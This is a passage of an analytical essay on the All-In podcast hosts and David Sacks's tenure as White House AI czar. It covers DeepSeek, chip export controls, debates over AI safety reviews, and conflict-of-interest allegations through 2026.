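Coal still provides most of China's power, and solar and wind most of its new capacity. Nuclear power supplies about 5 per cent of its electricity, against nearly a fifth in the United States, so it doesn't explain China's lead. Friedberg spoke of dozens of advanced "Gen 4" reactors of a gigawatt each, but the pebble-bed plant the hosts admired produces about 0.2 gigawatts, and most of the reactors under construction in China are conventional. Baker had made a more practical point on 6 December, that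 Texas leads the United States in solar power because it is easy to build there. The Trump administration shared the hosts' enthusiasm for nuclear power but cut the tax credits for solar and wind projects, which can be ready years sooner than reactors.

Laffont also connected electricity to export controls, arguing that if China one day had ten times America's power, it could make up for worse chips by running far more of them. This only works if China can manufacture the chips, and the controls were meant to limit its ability to do so.

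### DeepSeek

A week later the race was front-page news. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering, and it performed almost as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Much of the alarm came from reports that DeepSeek had needed only $6 million and about 2,000 chips.

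In All-In's *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B?, and Doge Delivers*, Sacks said that people in the industry would earlier have said China was six to twelve months behind on AI models, and might now say three to six. He thought the $6 million figure for DeepSeek's model was misleading because it covered a final training run, while the billion-dollar figures for American companies included hardware and years of research. He had heard that final runs at American companies cost tens of millions.

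DeepSeek's own paper shows that Sacks was right about the comparison. The figure is for V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and said this left out earlier research and experiments. Kalanick pointed out that DeepSeek had described its methods in enough detail for others to test whether they were cheap. Palihapitiya distrusted the estimates on both sides, since analysts who were bullish on Nvidia had reasons to want the low figure to be false.

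Sacks was less convincing about the chips. He cited an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including 10,000 H100s, which Washington had barred from China in 2022. Sacks said this didn't mean they had broken the law, because the founder had bought early. But Nvidia was only starting to ship H100s in volume when the ban came, so a large legal stockpile is unlikely. Either the estimate was wrong or DeepSeek and its parent got some chips despite the controls. Sacks allowed for the second when he said DeepSeek might have more chips that it wouldn't admit to. Nvidia later said that DeepSeek had used H800s, a weaker version made for China, and had acquired them lawfully.

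The sharpest disagreement was over whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Sacks said everyone he had talked to believed it had. DeepSeek's V3 model had identified itself as ChatGPT in five out of eight trials, and the company was vague about where it got the 800,000 reasoning samples it used to turn V3 into R1. He conceded that V3 could have picked up ChatGPT's answers innocently from the web, and that outsiders could not prove which explanation was true.

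Kalanick doubted that copying explained much of DeepSeek's success. He thought distilling o1 would take so many queries that OpenAI should have noticed, and the paper read to him like the work of real innovators. He said that when he ran Uber in China, local rivals copied each new feature within a week or two, then began to invent their own once they had nothing left to copy. Palihapitiya also admired the engineering, and thought scarcity had forced DeepSeek to be clever. It had found a training method that used less memory, and had bypassed Nvidia's standard programming tools to get more out of its chips.

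Calacanis had no sympathy for OpenAI, which he accused of taking other people's content, and he was glad that someone had released a strong model openly. Sacks found such enthusiasm "a little bit naive". He said that giving a model away makes sense for a company that is behind, because it undercuts the leaders. He also disagreed with his co-hosts' view that models would become worthless commodities, arguing that OpenAI had already moved on to o3.

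### Singapore and the export controls

After Sacks left the recording, the others turned to export controls. Palihapitiya cited claims that up to a quarter of Nvidia's revenue came from Singapore and that the chips went on to China. He said Singapore's hundred or so data centres used only 876 megawatts, which seemed far too little for so many chips. But Nvidia records sales by where it sends the bill, and it said that goods shipped to Singapore made up under 2 per cent of its revenue. Billing therefore explained most of the mismatch between chip sales and power use. Smuggling was still a real problem, and within a month Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers suspected of containing restricted Nvidia chips.

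Calacanis asked whether Washington should ban more chips or whether that was futile. Palihapitiya said he didn't know and trusted Sacks and Trump to decide. Friedberg feared that a cut-off would push China into building its own chip industry. Palihapitiya added that AI could help Chinese engineers design good chips for older, simpler factories. He gave the example of Groq, a chip company in which he had a stake.

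DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given a different view in 2024, saying that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. A shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek more efficient, but with the same skills and more chips it would have been a stronger competitor.

In office, Sacks became a leading advocate of selling American AI chips abroad. In May 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most countries, and Trump announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sacks argued that countries that couldn't buy American chips would turn to the Chinese company Huawei, and that America would win if the world built its AI on American technology. He made a similar argument about China itself. The administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, then reversed that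 decision in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

China hawks objected strongly to Nvidia's chip sales to China, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. They thought computing power was the main thing holding Chinese developers back. A Commerce Department official had estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, so Nvidia's sales could add a great deal to China's supply. The hawks also didn't believe that sales would keep China dependent on American chips, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Sacks lent this view some support in December 2025, when he said that China seemed to be rejecting Nvidia's H200 chip.

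Washington tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, much as Sacks estimated in January 2025.

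The case for withholding the best chips from China looks stronger than the case for selling them, at least for the next few years, because Chinese developers keep saying that computing power is their bottleneck. Sacks's argument works better for other countries, which may well buy from Huawei if they have no alternative. He was also right that widely used technology gives its makers influence, though Chinese developers have benefited from this too. Two House committee chairmen warned in November 2026 that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

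### Safety rules in a race

In 2026, Sacks opposed a 90-day review of AI models before release. The best argument for his position is that if China is only three to six months behind, such a review could use up half or all of America's lead. But a developer can keep training its next model during the review. A somewhat later release could even protect the lead if DeepSeek learned as much from OpenAI's models as Sacks believed, because release gives rivals the chance to distil a model.

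Some safety rules would directly help in the race with China. For example, SB 1047's duty to guard against theft matters more the closer the competition is. Identity checks on heavy users could make distillation harder, although Palihapitiya said on the DeepSeek episode that they would be the wrong response because they would slow innovation.

Chinese developers also work under rules, which require them to register public chatbots with the authorities and keep the answers politically acceptable. Palihapitiya played a clip in which DeepSeek's model began to name China in an answer about states resembling the one in Orwell's *1984*, then deleted it. He took this as a sign of distillation, but a censorship filter is the simpler explanation. Censorship did not stop DeepSeek from catching up to within months of OpenAI. It is a different burden from safety testing, so the comparison is limited,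 but DeepSeek's progress is evidence against the idea that any rule at all would make the US lose the race.

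## How the show changed once a host worked in the White House

Calacanis told listeners on 6 December 2024 that All-In "isn't going anywhere" and promised an episode every week except on holidays, in an opening he and Friedberg taped after the news broke. He joked that rumours of his becoming White House press secretary were premature, but that he would serve if asked. He was staying at Sacks's house and, according to Speak AI's transcript, said he had crossed Sacks's name off a robe and written in his own.

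### Who took Sacks's seat

Palihapitiya was also away that week, so Baker and Lonsdale filled in for him and Sacks. Calacanis introduced Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as politically to the right of Sacks. A week later Rabois, who had been at Stanford and then at PayPal with Sacks, took the seat. Levie, who appeared on 20 December, was the only one of the four from the other political side, and he welcomed the appointment. The four guests therefore included no opponent of Sacks's views on AI.

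In All-In's *Trump's Cabinet, Google's Quantum Chip, Apple's iOS Flop, TikTok Ban*, Friedberg asked Rabois whether he had wanted a government job, and Rabois answered that an investor who left the business for two to five years would never get back in. His husband, Jacob Helberg, was joining the administration to work on the economic side of foreign policy, and the group joked about which embassies their friends might get. Sacks avoided the problem Rabois described because his part-time status let him stay at Craft Ventures.

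### The terms of his return

Calacanis staged Sacks's return on 24 January 2025 as breaking news. He played a clip of Trump signing the crypto order, wished aloud that he could phone someone who knew about it, and pretended to end the show. Then Sacks, who had just come from the Oval Office, appeared on screen. He told the hosts they were "the first ones I'm actually talking to", but warned that his Fox Business interview, due in about an hour, might come out before the podcast.

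When Calacanis asked about the long-term plan for "David Sacks and the pod", Sacks said that anyone working for the White House needed a reason to speak in public, "because you don't wanna be making news that you're not supposed to". His reason that day was that the president had signed the orders and the White House wanted him to explain them. He expected to need a good reason for future visits too, but said he would try to come on whenever he could. He also expected the ethics review that kept him from shaping policy to take another couple of weeks.

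Until November, Sacks had been a commentator who could say what he liked about any politician. Under the new terms, he was explaining government policy with the government's approval, to an audience that knew him as a friend of the other three hosts. Calacanis appealed to Trump on air to let Sacks come on and "chew the fat", and suggested that the president might benefit.

Sacks appeared for less than 15 minutes. The hosts and Laffont asked him how big the Oval Office felt, what he remembered best from the inauguration and what brand of pen Trump had given him (a Sharpie). Friedberg asked how he had got the job. Nobody in the recording asked about his investments, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024) had raised the problem six weeks earlier. Calacanis had opened the episode by calling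 All-In a place with "zero censorship" whose hosts "call balls and strikes", meaning that they judge each case impartially.

This conversation is weak evidence of how the hosts treated Sacks later, because they were unlikely to ask him hard questions at a reunion after two months. But they had already grown somewhat closer to the new government. Much of the episode was about their inauguration weekend, including the Crypto Ball, a party at Peter Thiel's house and another at Mark Zuckerberg's, where Palihapitiya met the new head of the Federal Communications Commission.

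### How often he appeared, and whether the hosts pressed him

Sacks was back a week later for the DeepSeek episode, and he did not stay away for long after that. There seems to be no published count of his appearances. In December 2025, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, said that he "continues to co-host" the show while working at the White House, so the need for "a good reason" can't have kept him off it much.

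Sacks's co-hosts did contradict him. On the DeepSeek episode, he and Calacanis disagreed about whether to welcome the model's open release, and the guest, Kalanick, doubted that copying explained the model's success. But these disagreements were about a Chinese company. The others discussed export controls, on which Sacks was advising the president, only after he had left the recording. That order may have been accidental, but it meant that he did not have to defend the policy as an official.

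### "Winning the AI Race"

By the summer of 2025, the show had gained a standing in Washington that it lacked a year earlier. Sayre and Simonetti (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* that cabinet secretaries and senators were now frequent guests. The hosts had gone to the White House to talk economics with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and saw "all of the private rooms" while they were there. "It was one of the best days of my life," Friedberg said.

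On 23 July All-In and the Hill and Valley Forum, a bipartisan coalition of legislators and technology investors, co-hosted the launch of the AI Action Plan at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. Helberg, Rabois's husband, had co-founded the forum and was by then Trump's nominee for a senior State Department post. The event was a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race". Sacks had produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had also been a venture capitalist, and presented it on stage beside his co-hosts.

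Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, described an audience of several hundred who stood and cheered for Vice President JD Vance. Vance told them that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death", they should blame their own leaders. Other guests included Kratsios and the heads of the two leading American AI chip designers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Friedberg said AI was "not destroying jobs" and accused the media of spreading a false story about it. Trump gave the main address, his first major speech on AI since returning to office, according to NYSE's *Winning the AI Race*, and signed three executive orders on stage.

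Goldman's account mentions no speaker who opposed the plan. Most governments launch policies to friendly audiences, but it is less usual for the official who wrote the policy to host the show that launches it, because the show then benefits from his government position. The plan also promoted exports of American AI technology, which Huang and Su sell.

The New York Times later reported that All-In had asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other parts of the event. Some officials were worried enough about the arrangement that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, stepped in to prevent All-In from being the only host. The $1 million was an asking price, which doesn't show what any company paid or whether the show profited from the event. But Wiles's reported intervention suggests that Trump's opponents weren't the only people who objected.

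### The investments and the waivers

Federal law makes it a crime for an official to take part in government decisions that affect his finances. The White House can waive the ban, but it is supposed to explain why the official's remaining interests are unlikely to compromise his work. Sacks received one waiver for crypto and another for AI. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public.

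Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" because the government was promising not to prosecute conduct that would normally break the law.

The Times published its investigation on 30 November 2025. It reported that Sacks had positioned himself well to profit from Trump's policies and had made recommendations that ran counter to national security advice, according to the summary in *It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (Nusca, 2025). The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* lists the main allegations, which covered his push for looser chip exports, his part in a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, and his support for the GENIUS Act, a crypto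 law from which one of Craft's companies stood to gain. It also lists the allegation that his office had raised the profile of All-In.

Sacks had hired a defamation law firm to write to the Times while its reporters were still working on their story. He later said that his side had "debunked in detail" the accusations the paper put to him before publication, and that the paper had ignored or misrepresented the facts. The Times said it remained confident in its reporting. Sacks declined to speak to NPR about the affair but responded on All-In, saying he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of promising investments. According to Michigan Public, he also said that the job had brought him no benefit and had cost him a lot of money. He added that the federal Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments.

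His answer counters the charge that he took an unpaid job to get rich. It is weaker on the investments he kept, because a loss on xAI shares does not show whether looser rules would raise the value of several hundred other companies. The count of 400 may exaggerate the problem, though, since many software companies had some tie to AI by 2025, and a policy that helps the whole industry differs from a favour to one firm. An outsider would need to know how much each stake was worth and how each decision affected it, but Sacks did not have to publish his assets because he was a special government employee.

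### Access to power, or promotion

Dozens of Sacks's friends in the technology industry defended him on X. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote that he had known him for decades and had "never seen him sharper or more necessary". In September 2026, White House spokesman Kush Desai argued more generally to Basu that Trump's "open line of communication with tech leaders" was a major reason for America's growing lead in technology. The Biden administration, by contrast, had castigated those leaders, he said.

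A listener who followed All-In in 2025 could hear the president's AI adviser talk for an hour at a time, which few officials of his rank do. He spoke to people who understood the technology and explained his reasoning about China and chips at greater length than he could in a press briefing.

*Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) discussed the problem that many of the people who know most about an industry have money in it. The problem is real, but Sacks's arrangement was not the only way to deal with it. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, held a full-time post that required Senate confirmation. Sacks's account of his obligations to Craft's investors suggests that he might not have accepted a stricter arrangement.

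Critics thought the podcast and AI policy had begun to serve each other. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused Sacks in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy "to the benefit of industry". The complaint also applies to his co-hosts, who invest in technology and could gain from lighter regulation without holding office. Palihapitiya had a stake in the chip company Groq when he discussed chip policy on the show. Still, all four hosts had favoured light regulation before any of them had a government role, so their shared interest does not prove that they changed their opinions to suit it.

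Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked Sacks from the right and cared less about Sacks's investments. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he told NPR in December 2025, shortly after lobbying against Sacks's policies at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate. He claimed that opening a nail salon in Washington involved ten times more regulation than developing one of the most dangerous technologies ever invented, and he wanted AI companies to pause their pursuit of superintelligence.

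Bannon also feared that the industry would ask taxpayers to rescue it if the boom in AI investment collapsed. Sacks had been among the loudest advocates of a government rescue in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and the federal government guaranteed $175 billion in deposits. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Weeks later he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would "risk recession" and that the country must not go backwards. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone seeking a bailout would make the second argument.

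### Out of office, still in the room

Sacks stopped being czar on 26 March 2026, when he had used up his time as a temporary employee. *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, from Fox Business, cited a senior White House adviser who said Sacks would keep the czar's duties alongside the science council, but he kept only the council role. Friedberg, Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen also sit on the council. On the January 2025 episode, Calacanis had recommended Friedberg for a seat, saying this would put "2 besties" in and around the White House.

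Sacks still had access to Trump after leaving the job. According to R&D World, Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on reviewing frontier models, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand after Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called him to object to the order's 90-day review. The milder order followed in June. Nobody can say how much Sacks's call mattered, because Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that would have had to submit their models.

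Others from the show also gained influence. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in for absent hosts, helped devise Trump Accounts, the administration's investment accounts for children. Calacanis still criticised Trump, but not over AI, so the show had no regular dissenter on the subject where its hosts had the most influence.

### September 2026

That month Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, caused alarm in Washington with his warnings about AI safety. Basu reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode describing the reaction as an orchestrated campaign by "doomers", a mocking term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

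Whether Coxon was right doesn't depend on whether the reaction was organised, though some of it may well have been, as advocacy usually is. Employees of leading AI companies had called for a slowdown two months earlier. The hosts' side was organised too. Sacks had endorsed an operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation.

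Three days after the episode, Huang paused a live interview at the All-In Summit, the show's annual conference, to take a call from Trump. The audience welcomed the president raucously as he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". In May, his own officials had been worried enough about Anthropic's Mythos to consider holding back new models for three months. At the end of September, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that several companies had signed a voluntary accord to submit their work to internal and external reviews.

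According to Basu, people inside AI companies feared that the public would come to see any warning about catastrophic risk as an attack on Trump. All-In had made that more likely, because its hosts had treated the warnings as a political campaign and, three days later, the president drew applause at their conference for rejecting them.

Soon afterwards, Trump announced a new AI czar post. Palihapitiya was mentioned as a candidate but did not get the job. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he called a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton, a former head of the SEC, had told CNBC in September that AI was a national security issue and that a pause was a bad strategy because other countries would carry on. NPR lists three other members of the force, two of whom came from the hosts' world of tech and venture capital. Scott Kupor, who runs the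 federal personnel office, had been a managing partner at Andreessen's investment firm, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, had been a senior executive at Uber under Kalanick.
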